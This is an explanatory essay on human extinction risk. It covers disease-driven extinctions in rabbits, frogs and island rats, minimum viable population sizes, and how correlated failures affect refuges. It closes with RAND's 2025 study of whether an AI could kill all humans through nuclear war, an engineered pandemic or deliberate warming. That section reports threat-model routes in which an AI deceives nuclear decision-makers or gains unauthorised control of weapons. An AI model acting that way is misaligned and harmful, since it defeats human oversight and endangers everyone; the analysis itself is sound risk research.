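According to Kaebnick and colleagues, the US Endangered Species Act appears to permit eliminating screwworms and disease-carrying mosquitoes, because it exempts insect pests that pose an "overwhelming and overriding risk" to people. The Act has no such exemption for rodents, but it protects a species only after the government has listed it as endangered, which usually requires evidence that its numbers have already fallen. By then a gene drive could have spread through much of the population.

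## Rabbits, frogs and island rats: when a disease kills off its host

There are few clear cases of a disease wiping out a whole species, even though an infectious disease, like a gene drive, spreads through a population without anyone having to find the last animals. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) cites a survey that could attribute only 31 of 833 plant and animal extinctions to disease. The true number is probably higher, since biologists rarely took samples from a species while it was dying out, and *Disease and the dynamics of extinction* (McCallum, 2012) says that firm evidence is extremely difficult to gather in retrospect. Still, theory also suggests that such extinctions should be rare, because a disease usually runs short of hosts before they are all dead.

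### Why a disease usually fades first

In the simplest model, a sick animal infects others by meeting them, and it meets fewer as the population thins out. Let N be the number of animals per square kilometre, β the share of them that one sick animal infects each day, and D the number of days it stays infectious. If all the others are healthy, it infects

R = βDN

of them before it dies or recovers. The disease spreads only if R is above 1, which means

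N > 1/(βD)

Suppose a sick animal infects 0.4% of the healthy animals in its square kilometre each day for ten days. The threshold is then 1/(0.004 × 10), or 25 animals per square kilometre. At a density of 100, each sick animal infects four others and the disease spreads. Once only 25 healthy animals are left per square kilometre, each sick one infects one more, and the number of cases then falls.

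The deaths do not stop at 25, because many animals are already sick by then and go on infecting others for a while. If every infected animal dies and none are born during the outbreak, the share s that escapes infection is given by

s = e^(−R(1−s))

where R is its value at the start. R(1−s) is the number of times the average animal is exposed, and the right-hand side is the chance of avoiding every exposure. When R is 4, about 2% escape, even though the disease kills every animal it infects.

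| R at the start | Share that escapes | Survivors of 1,000,000 | Survivors of 1,000 | Survivors of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 203,000 | 203 | 10 |
| 4 | 2% | 20,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 2,500 | 2 or 3 | probably none |

A new disease can also die out by chance. According to *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence*, the chance that a single case starts an epidemic is 1 − 1/R, so when R is 4, one introduction in four dies out. A disease that takes hold may still disappear from a small population later, as the statistician Bartlett proposed for measles in small towns.

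### When the host can die first

De Castro and Bolker (2005), in *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction*, began from the result that a disease with one host and density-dependent transmission always dies out before the host does. They then compared the theoretical exceptions with field reports.

One exception is a disease whose transmission does not depend on density. *Experimental investigation of alternative transmission functions* explains that modellers usually treat sexually transmitted and insect-borne infections this way, because they assume an animal makes the same number of contacts however many others there are. An animal that finds four mates in a crowd may still find four in a sparse population. R then stays at 4 as the population shrinks, and the sick make up a growing share of the remaining animals. In the model above, if every infected animal dies, this change alone reduces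 the survivors from 2% to zero.

Tasmanian devils, which are meat-eating marsupials, have had a contagious facial cancer since at least 1996. They catch it by biting each other, often when mating, so *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* warned that there might be no threshold population density below which it stops spreading. The cancer is nearly always fatal and has spread across most of the devils' range, but *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the devils persist. McCallum and his co-authors describe rapid evolution in devil genes related to resistance.

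A reservoir host also removes the threshold, because it can keep infecting the vulnerable species down to the last animal. Soil or water can have the same effect if the pathogen survives there. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome in North American bats can live in their caves without them, so a few remaining bats can catch it as easily as a large colony.

The last exception is a host population that was small to begin with, where the 2% that escape may be one animal. Deredec and Courchamp point out that small host populations are prone to extinction for reasons unrelated to disease, including Allee effects. For example, if a disease fades at 25 animals per square kilometre but the host needs 30 to find mates, the disease has still caused an extinction. The clearest case is *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian land snail. Other causes had already removed it from the wild when an infection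 killed the last known members of the species in a colony at London Zoo.

De Castro and Bolker found that field studies of extinctions caused by disease most often cite small populations and reservoir hosts as factors. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* says that no disease confined to one species was known to have driven that whole species extinct.

### Myxomatosis in Australia

European settlers introduced rabbits to Australia, where they ruined crops and pasture. By 1950 there were 600 million of them, according to *Rabbit Biocontrol*, a page from CSIRO, the national science agency. That year government scientists released the myxoma virus, which causes only a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, and *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* reports that the first strain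 killed 99.8% of infected animals. At that rate, about 1.2 million rabbits would have survived even if every rabbit in Australia had caught it.

Many rabbits never caught myxomatosis. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) reports that the virus reduced rabbit numbers by over 90%. The National Museum of Australia puts deaths at around 500 million, which would be 83% of the CSIRO total. By either estimate, tens of millions of rabbits were left.

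Within two years the virus had produced many variants, most of them weaker. A rabbit that took longer to die gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus and carry it to the next rabbit, so the milder strains spread better. Most of these milder strains still killed 70% to 95% of the rabbits they infected.

The rabbits also became more resistant. Cooke and colleagues collected the results of 37 trials in which researchers had infected wild-caught Australian rabbits with known strains between 1950 and 1995. In 1961 the original strain killed only 71% of rabbits from one district in Victoria. Survival there had risen from about one in 500 to nearly three in ten in little more than a decade. Rabbits breed at about a year old, so that was roughly ten generations. The survivors of each outbreak had plenty of food and little competition, so they raised many resistant young.

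Resistance then levelled off for 10 to 15 years. It began to climb again after scientists introduced European rabbit fleas, which spread the virus among young rabbits in winter and made outbreaks deadlier. Rabbit numbers fell again, then partly recovered. In Britain, where the fleas were already present when the virus arrived in 1953, resistance grew more slowly, and rabbit numbers did not recover sharply until about 1990. Cooke and colleagues suggest that many British survivors had avoided infection and so had no special resistance to pass on.

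Mosquitoes and fleas carried the virus, so its transmission may not have depended much on rabbit density. If so, the rabbits survived because some were never infected and a few of the infected recovered, not because their density fell below the threshold the virus needed to spread. Greater resistance in the rabbits probably favoured more virulent strains later on, so the case does not show that diseases always become mild.

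### The chytrid fungus and the count of 90

Chytridiomycosis is a skin disease of frogs and other amphibians. The fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* is responsible for nearly all the known damage. It came from Asia, and the amphibian trade carried it around the world. Frogs began disappearing in Australia and the Americas in the 1970s, but nobody identified the fungus until 1998. *Tracking, Synthesizing, and Sharing Global Batrachochytrium Data at AmphibianDisease.org* attributes the delay partly to a general belief that a fungus could not drive a species to extinction.

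The usual estimate of the losses comes from Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*. They combined the Red List, published studies and the judgement of amphibian experts around the world. Where possible, they relied on infections diagnosed in animals that had died in the wild. But most of the declines came before 1998, so for many species they checked whether the pattern of decline matched the disease. They concluded that the disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species. Of these, 90 were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers.

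Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce the evidence ratings from the published data. In the original ratings, 23 of the 501 species had robust surveys from before and after the decline, about 58 were listed on expert opinion alone, and the other 420 had some correlative evidence. When the critics applied the stated rules to the data table, more than half the species changed category, and many dropped to expert opinion only. For 21 species rated as having better evidence than expert opinion, the only reference was a single survey of experts. The critics accepted that the fungus had harmed amphibians but doubted that anyone had shown which species it had harmed, or how many.

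Scheele's team replied in *Response to Comment on "Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity"* (2020) that the critics had looked at four columns of a table and ignored much of the evidence in 454 references. They also defended using old papers that attributed declines to other causes. A 1989 study, for example, linked the decline of Australia's corroboree frogs to drought because nobody yet knew about the fungus, and later work showed that the disease was involved. The team added that the critics' method cast doubt even on some of the best-documented cases.

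The reply is persuasive on the old papers, since no one could have diagnosed an undiscovered disease. It is less persuasive on the ratings, which other researchers should be able to check. The figure of 90 is best read as an informed estimate, since some of the presumed extinctions it includes may be wrong. Researchers at Michigan State University counted between 18 and 32 rediscovered species of harlequin frog, or 25% to 37% of the possible extinctions in that group, according to Reptiles Magazine's *32 harlequin frog species thought extinct rediscovered*. One of them, Ecuador's Jambato frog, was found in 2016 after being presumed extinct for nearly 30 years (Science News' *Some harlequin frogs — presumed extinct — have been rediscovered*). But Mongabay's *A tale of two frogs* (2024) cites a finding that 92% of rediscovered amphibians were still highly threatened years later.

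Even a much lower count would make this the most destructive wildlife disease on record. Reservoirs explain much of the damage. Tadpoles can carry the fungus in their mouthparts, more tolerant frog species live in the same streams, and it also survives in the water. The fungus therefore keeps killing a rare species long after a disease without reservoirs would have faded. Unlike the myxoma virus, it has also stayed highly virulent in places where researchers have checked.

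Scheele and colleagues found milder declines in species with large ranges. They suggest that a large range is more likely to include places too warm or dry for the fungus, but add that a disappearance is also easier to confirm in a small range. Of the 292 surviving species with known trends, 60 showed early signs of recovery.

### The Christmas Island rats

Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, had two native species of rat, Maclear's rat and the bulldog rat. Visitors found them abundant in 1887. Black rats probably came ashore from the steamship *Hindustan* in 1899. Soon afterwards, people saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths, and both species had apparently vanished by 1908. H. E. Durham, a parasitologist who examined some of the animals, blamed a trypanosome, a single-celled blood parasite, and thought fleas had carried it from the black rats.

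A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues tested 21 museum skins for the parasite's DNA (*Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, 2008). They found it in six of the 18 rats collected after the black rats arrived, including one that Durham had reported as infected, but in none of the three from before 1899. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* calls this the only study to meet reasonable standards for blaming a mammal's extinction mainly on disease.

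The evidence is still thin. Only two of the six positive skins came from native rats, and a second laboratory confirmed only one of those two. The three early skins were all from bulldog rats and the later native skins were all from Maclear's rats, so the study did not compare early and later skins of the same species. Three clean skins are also weak evidence that the parasite was absent, because if a third of the rats had carried it all along, a sample of three would miss it about 30% of the time.

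Wyatt and colleagues therefore considered other explanations. Some specimens looked like hybrids, but their DNA was that of ordinary black rats, so the native species had not simply interbred with them. Black rats might have killed or outcompeted the native rats, but they live alongside Pacific rats on eight of the Marshall Islands. That comparison is imperfect because Pacific rats have colonised islands across an ocean and may cope with rivals better than a species that evolved alone. A stronger point in favour of disease is that the island's native shrew, which rat trypanosomes probably could not infect, was still alive in 1985.

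If the parasite was responsible, the black rats were its reservoir, since most of them survive infection. The native rats may have been numerous. Christmas Island covers 135 square kilometres and would have held 160,000 to 310,000 of them at the density of the rats on Henderson Island. But they all lived on one island, within reach of the newly arrived black rats, and had no previous exposure to the parasite.

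### Which exceptions could apply to humans

Humans start from a large population of 8.3 billion, so even the 0.25% that escape in the bottom row of the table would be about 21 million people.

Transmission that does not depend on density is a more realistic concern. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* reviews blood-test data for several diseases that pass directly between people, and finds them broadly consistent with the same R in communities of different sizes. That makes sense if villagers have about as many close contacts as city dwellers. An epidemic within a community might then slow little as people die. But the model that ends in extinction also assumes that all survivors keep mixing with each other. People on a remote island may have no contact with the sick, and people elsewhere can avoid each other once they know about the danger.

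A human disease can also have an animal reservoir, as Guinea worm does in dogs, though smallpox had none. A reservoir would matter most for survivors who had hidden from the first epidemic, because they could catch the disease from animals later. But the host animals would have to live everywhere people do. In Hawaii, at least 12 species of land bird disappeared around 1900, about when avian malaria was first detected there. Several of the remaining species survive only at high altitudes, where it is too cold for malaria to spread.

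Evolution would also help humans less than it helped the rabbits, because human generations are much longer. Humans would have to rely on medicine, isolation and existing differences in immunity.

None of the species that died out was as numerous and widespread as humans. Rabbits come closest, and they survived. The frogs and rats that died out mostly had small ranges, which they shared with other species that kept the disease circulating. On this evidence, disease alone is unlikely to cause human extinction, although none of these diseases was designed to cause extinction. Disease would be more dangerous if another catastrophe had already reduced humanity to a few small groups, but it would still have to reach every group.

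## How many people would have to survive

A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave about 830,000 alive, roughly the population of San Francisco. One forecasting tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, which would require killing more than 99.9999% of people.

The survivors' numbers could recover quickly. In 80,000 Hours' podcast compilation *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), the researcher Luisa Rodriguez says the world's population grew fastest in the 1960s, at 2.2% a year. She assumes growth of about 1% a year for a world of farmers without industry.

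| Share killed | Survivors | Years to regain 8.3 billion at 2.2% | Years at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 million | 110 | 230 |
| 99% | 83 million | 210 | 460 |
| 99.9% | 8.3 million | 320 | 690 |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | 420 | 930 |
| 99.999% | 83,000 | 530 | 1,160 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 | 630 | 1,390 |

Each extra nine in the percentage of people killed, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the number of survivors by ten but adds only a century or two to the recovery. If the surviving population can grow at all, starting with 83,000 people instead of 83 million makes fairly little difference in the long run. But a population of a few thousand scattered, hungry people might not be able to grow.

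### The smallest group that could last

Under geneticists' 50/500 rule of thumb, an effective population of 50 avoids serious harm from inbreeding in the short term, and 500 keeps enough genetic variety for the population to adapt in the long term. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters in England and Wales, reports a proposal to double both numbers, which other geneticists think unnecessary. If the effective population is a tenth of the actual population, the usual ratio, the rule implies about 500 people in the short term and 5,000 in the long term, or twice as many in the stricter version. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average minimum of about 7,300 adults across 102 vertebrate populations, though few of those animals could store food or plan to avoid inbreeding,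 as people can.

Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, puts the human minimum lower, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Her example of a recovery from such low numbers is the Ashkenazi Jews. They number about 10 million and, by an estimate she cites, descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population still grew rapidly. *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews* gives a larger effective size for the founding population, about 1,560. The founders could also trade with the many other Europeans around them, so their recovery is mainly evidence about genetics.

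A group cut off from everyone else has to do all its own work. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimated how many people that would take on Mars. Settlers can spend about 31% of their lives working, after allowing for sleep, meals, childhood and old age. In a larger group, people share workshops and water systems, so each person has less to do. If a task would take a lone settler r hours a year, each of n settlers spends

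r / n^α

hours on it, where α is higher for tasks that are easier to share. The smallest workable group is the one in which the hours for all the tasks just fit into the working time.

Salotti's answer was 110 people, close to the 98 that Marin and Beluffi got by simulating many generations of a small group. Salotti calls the 110 a rough estimate, and it depends heavily on α. For example, if a lone settler would need ten times the hours available, the group needs about 100 people when α is 0.5, 320 when it is 0.4, and 47 when it is 0.6.

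Other estimates for Mars vary far more. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* cites a simulation in which 22 settlers were enough, but the colony only had to keep at least ten members for 28 years. Zach Weinersmith, who has written a book on space settlement, told 80,000 Hours that the lowest figure he had found for an economically independent settlement was 100,000 people. Survivors on Earth would have air, soil and rain, and could manage without modern industry, so they should need far fewer people.

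Birth rates may matter more than either genes or labour. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, asked whether small numbers alone could have ended that species about 40,000 years ago. They based their simulated Neanderthals on the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers and ran each population for up to 10,000 years in Vortex, the program used for the great auk. Inbreeding endangered only groups of about 50. An Allee effect was much more dangerous. In the model, the share of women who give birth each year is

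0.33 × N/(N + A)

where N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. When A is zero, each woman has a child every three years and the population grows by about 0.8% a year. When A is 301, women in a population of 1,000 have a child about every four years, and that population died out in all ten runs. Four-year gaps are common among living hunter-gatherers.

The number of people made little difference to whether they survived. In a version of the model without random events, even 70,000 people would die out if women gave birth every 3.84 years, because growth of 0.8% a year leaves little margin. Survivors of a modern catastrophe might have lower death rates, since they would know about germs and clean water. But they might also have fewer children if food was short or they thought their children would have no future.

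### The disputed bottleneck

Human ancestors may once have survived in very low numbers for more than 100,000 years. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (2023), Wangjie Hu and colleagues analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that only about 1,280 breeding individuals were alive at any time between about 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The whole population would have been larger, as the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* points out. At the usual ratio of total population to breeding individuals, it would have been about 13,000.

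Hu's method, FitCoal, estimates past population sizes from the frequencies of genetic variants. In a sample of genomes, some variants appear once, some twice and so on, and past changes in population size affect how many variants fall into each group. But quite different histories can produce almost the same pattern.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, showed that this could have caused FitCoal to give a false result. They found that a history with only a mild decline would produce nearly the same pattern as Hu's bottleneck. When they gave FitCoal the pattern from the mild history, it still reported a sharp bottleneck, while two other methods roughly recovered the true history. They also noted that Hu's team had found the bottleneck only in African populations, which makes little sense because African and non-African populations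 had not yet separated 900,000 years ago. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that the model with the bottleneck fitted the data worse than one without it.

Hu and several of the original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They used ten billion simulations to compare FitCoal with mushi, the program Deng's team had used to build the mild history. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal's estimates matched the simulations in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi's were off by a factor of about 100. FitCoal also recovered a bottleneck from simulated data that contained one, and mushi did not. The team now reports no significant difference between African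 and non-African populations.

That answers the objection about Africa. But even if FitCoal detects real bottlenecks, it could still report false ones, which was Deng's main complaint. Gutenkunst (2026), in *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins*, calls the bottleneck claim "highly contentious" and cites a 2025 analysis that found little support for it in three kinds of genetic evidence. FitCoal also assumes that human ancestors formed a single, freely mixing population. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* found that a model with two lineages that separated and later mixed fit the data better.

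If the bottleneck was real, a population of perhaps 13,000 lasted for almost 5,000 generations, which would be encouraging. But those ancestors had always lived by hunting and gathering, which most people today have never done.

### Groups that fail together

Survivors of a worldwide catastrophe would probably be spread over many places. Suppose there are 1,000 refuges and each has only a 1% chance of lasting. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Now suppose that, with probability c, a common cause destroys every refuge at once. If there are n refuges and each otherwise survives with probability s, the chance of extinction is

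c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ⁿ

| Refuges, each with a 1% chance | Extinction risk if independent | Extinction risk with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 5.004% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 5% |

With 1,000 refuges, the risk is almost exactly c, and adding more barely reduces it. The risk then depends mainly on whether anything could reach all of them.

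Misjudging every refuge in the same way has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that conditions after the catastrophe are much harsher than anyone expected, so that each refuge has only a one in 10,000 chance of success. There would then be about a 90% chance that all 1,000 fail. The overall risk of losing them all would be about 9%, even if no single event struck every refuge.

Rodriguez argues that most catastrophes affect different regions too unevenly to be a common cause. In the models she cites, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C but the Southern Hemisphere by only 5 to 10°C, so people could probably still farm in parts of the south. She gives an extremely large asteroid impact as an example of a catastrophe that would be equally severe everywhere.

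### Rodriguez's three catastrophes

Rodriguez considered three catastrophes, using a world population of 8 billion, and judged whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share killed | Other damage | Survivors | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | 800 million | Very unlikely |
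| 99.99% | Ruined infrastructure and a severe nuclear winter, after a war that also involved biological weapons | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

In one sentence of her essay, she calls extinction in the worst case "fairly likely", but that seems to be a slip, because she calls it "fairly unlikely" in both the summary and the final judgement.

Part of her case is that survivors could live on food the dead left behind. With 800,000 survivors, the stored food would spoil before they could eat it all, so they would probably have a decade or more to learn to farm and fish. Many would already know how to farm, since 1 to 2 billion people are subsistence farmers today. Small groups could also find each other. If the survivors lived in bands of 100 spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area to find another.

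Some historical evidence counts against this optimism. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died after they became stranded in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt there, although the Inuit lived well in the region. Rodriguez replies that modern survivors would have lighters, knives and survival manuals. She checked one popular manual for the knowledge such expeditions had lacked and found almost all of it, or a close substitute. But cold, frightened people might not be able to learn it in time.

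Rodriguez then calculated how pessimistic one would have to be to expect extinction. If the 800,000 survivors formed 800 groups of 1,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99% chance for each, the risk would be 45%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too high for a group that large. At 90%, the highest figure she would accept, the risk falls to about one in 5,000, so the result depends heavily on the chance assumed for each group. The calculation also assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others', although a nuclear winter would affect them all to some degree.

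Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to between 8,000 and 80,000. That is far above her minimum of 100 to 1,000, because the survivors would be spread out and many groups would starve or die in local disasters.

She acknowledges that her analysis is rough. She spent an hour or less on several of the questions and describes the sources for her supply estimates as particularly poor. In the worst case, she is unsure how often droughts, storms and disease would strike, and whether groups might avoid each other, perhaps for fear of infection, for so long that each stayed too small to survive. None of her cases includes a second catastrophe or anyone trying to kill every survivor.

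### Islands, bunkers and isolated peoples

Islands are the refuges people mention most often. The discussion on 80,000 Hours mentions New Zealand, Tasmania and the Pacific islands, and Rodriguez adds Chile because survivors on its long coast could fish. An island can close its borders to keep out a disease, and islands in the far south would be among the places least affected by a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. New Zealand has five million people, 1,000 times the tournament's threshold. But most islands depend on imported fuel, medicines and machine parts, and a change in the climate would still affect them.

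A bunker protects a small group from a danger that passes, such as radioactive fallout. Food need not be the main limit. David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after disasters, says that a 150-litre drum of dry food lasts one person a year. At that rate, food for 100 people for ten years would fill 150 cubic metres, or about three large shipping containers. They would also need water, power and clean air throughout, and land they could farm when they came out. A group of only 50 would be in the size range where Vaesen and colleagues found inbreeding dangerous, unless it later joined other survivors.

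Peoples who avoid contact with the outside world already live without electricity or trade, so a collapse elsewhere might hardly affect them. They could also be the last to be exposed to a disease that spreads from person to person, but they might be more vulnerable to it than anyone else. By one estimate, diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population.

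These refuges have different weaknesses, so a single disaster is unlikely to destroy them all. To do so, it would probably have to change conditions worldwide for longer than stored supplies last, or be caused by someone who kept looking for survivors.

### Survivors who are hunted

The survivors Rodriguez describes can rebuild because the killing stops. If it continues, humans, like pigs and horses, will decline when they are killed faster than they can replace their losses. Because humans breed slowly, this takes a lower rate of killing. A population that grows by 2% a year shrinks if hunters remove more than about 2% of it annually, whereas feral pigs can withstand annual losses of 46%.

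Suppose 830,000 people survive a catastrophe, and each year their numbers grow by 2% and a pursuer then kills 10% of them. The population shrinks by 8.2% a year, since 1.02 × 0.90 = 0.918.

| Share killed each year | Years until fewer than 5,000 remain | Years until fewer than one remains |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 480 | 1,280 |
| 5% | 162 | 433 |
| 10% | 60 | 159 |
| 20% | 25 | 67 |

An opponent in no hurry could therefore kill the remaining survivors with a fairly low rate of killing. The hard part would be keeping that rate up as people became scarce. This was expensive even with the goats on Santiago, which did not know they were being hunted. People would know, and they would hide, move and warn each other.

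The pursuer would also have to reach everyone. If 1% of the 830,000 people lived somewhere it never searched, those 8,300 would grow to about 27,000 after 60 years, while the rest would fall to under 5,000. But a pursuer that could search everywhere would be a common cause of failure, since a search method that worked in one refuge might work in the others. Having many refuges would then offer much less protection than calculated under the assumption that they fail independently.

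### What the survival record shows

*Homo sapiens* has survived ice ages, eruptions and epidemics for about 300,000 years, nearly all of that time without modern technology. If the yearly risk of extinction had been one in 100,000 throughout, the chance of lasting this long would have been about 5%. A higher natural risk is therefore hard to reconcile with how long the species has survived.

The argument has a weakness, because nobody would be alive to look back on a history in which humans had died out. Geology provides a partly separate check. Denkenberger estimates that an asteroid large enough to block out the sun strikes once every 10 to 100 million years, and that an eruption that large happens once every 100,000 to a million years. Such an eruption might not dim the sun for long enough to cause mass starvation, though. Past survival is also an imperfect guide to natural risks today,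 because earlier humans were few but could feed themselves, while billions of people now depend on trade and electricity.

The record is much too short to set a low limit on the risk from new dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the same 5% standard, human survival over that time is evidence only against an extinction risk from them above about 3.6% a year, which is more than 3,000 times the limit for natural risks. Humans have never shared the world with a superintelligence, so there is no record for that danger.

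## RAND's 2025 study of whether an AI could kill everyone

In the May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, examined the physical means an AI could use to kill every human. They did not ask whether an AI would try, and they excluded any collapse of society that left survivors.

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and then tried to disprove it. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would not prove it, since the team might not have thought of every scenario. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that only might work does not count against it.

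The team preferred this to estimating a probability. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but the team doubted that such figures help policymakers. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Vermeer said they were "better understood as prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction.

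The team chose three dangers that people commonly regard as threats to the whole species.

| Scenario | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | Too few weapons for so many scattered people |
| Engineered pandemic | Undetermined, but the team could not rule it out | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Deliberate global warming | Yes, in principle | Working on an industrial scale without anyone noticing |

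### Nuclear war

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in total. Vermeer writes that even an AI that could launch them all would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too dispersed for the explosions to reach everyone. If the warheads were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have to destroy about 12,000 square kilometres, a square 110 km on each side. Attacks on cities would kill far more people per warhead, but billions of people live elsewhere. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation.

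The remaining danger is nuclear winter. Burning cities would produce huge amounts of soot. In the lower atmosphere, soot settles or rain washes it out within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can block sunlight for years. Crops could then fail on continents that no warhead had hit.

Vermeer's team argued that a nuclear war would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. That limits how bad a nuclear winter could be, but a smaller disaster might still kill everyone. The climate models that Rodriguez cites are better evidence that some people would survive, because in them the Southern Hemisphere cools much less than the Northern.

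Those models are disputed. At the request of the US Congress, a National Academies committee reviewed the science in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee set out four scenarios for others to model, the largest with 2,000 warheads, and suggested that countries at war would probably use about half their arsenals. It did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not predict the effects of any particular war.

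RAND's imaginary AI would fire six times as many warheads as that. The committee criticised many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have, but RAND's extreme case falls between those studies and the modern scenarios. The cooling might not be six times as great, because once smoke blocks most of the light, more smoke may make little difference.

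The committee also warned that uncertainty builds up along the chain of cause and effect. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, counts six links, from how countries use the weapons to how societies respond. If each link's estimate is typically off by a factor of two and the effects multiply, the final answer will typically be off by a factor of about 5.5 (2^√6) if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 64 (2^6) if they all point the same way.

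According to Ross, the main disagreement is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. University scientists have calculated that a war between the United States and Russia could cool the world as much as the coldest part of the last ice age, or more. Scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories think severe cooling is unlikely. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests affect their judgement, but agrees that real uncertainties remain. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

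Even the severe estimates fall short of extinction. Humans survived the last ice age, although they had thousands of years to adapt and did not depend on farming. Estimates of deaths in a full-scale nuclear war exceed five billion, which could still leave around three billion people alive.

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of experts set up by the medical journal, seems to take the opposite view from RAND. It published its report in October 2026. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) quotes the commission's co-chair, Natalia Kanem, as saying that nuclear war leading to famine and the malicious use of AI each carry a "non-zero risk of human extinction" this century. The commission argues that the famine would affect every region, including those far from the fighting, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat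 to Humanity*.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. A famine can affect every region without killing everyone in any of them, and a "non-zero" risk is compatible with RAND's view that people would probably survive. The commission had no past case to model, so it relied on expert opinion and the forecasting tournament. The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, while RAND's definition required everyone to die.

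Some of the harm from a nuclear war would come much later, because damage to the ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. People exposed while the ozone layer was damaged would stay at higher risk for life, so the deaths would continue for a century. Thousands of deaths among the nearly two billion people in those three countries would not threaten the species.

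RAND's nuclear finding therefore seems reasonable for one war followed by one nuclear winter, but it does not rule out AI causing a nuclear war. The team considered three routes: a government could give AI a part in nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make them, or it could gain unauthorised control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the report found that strict safeguards prevent this "at present", but that this could change if governments built AI into the chain of decisions. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* notes that the report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious dangers, though it does not expect either to cause extinction.

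### An engineered pandemic

Human societies have survived every natural plague so far, but Vermeer's team thought that an engineered pandemic could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. The number of survivors would then depend mainly on how many people never caught it. If a disease reaches a share a of the world's N people and kills a share k of those it reaches, the number left is

N(1 − ak)

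| Share of people the disease reaches | Survivors if it kills 99.99% of them | Survivors if it kills all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 84 million | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 1.7 million | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 838,000 | 8,300 |

In the top row, a disease that kills everyone it infects leaves almost as many survivors as one that kills all but one in 10,000, because nearly all the survivors in both cases are people the disease never reaches.

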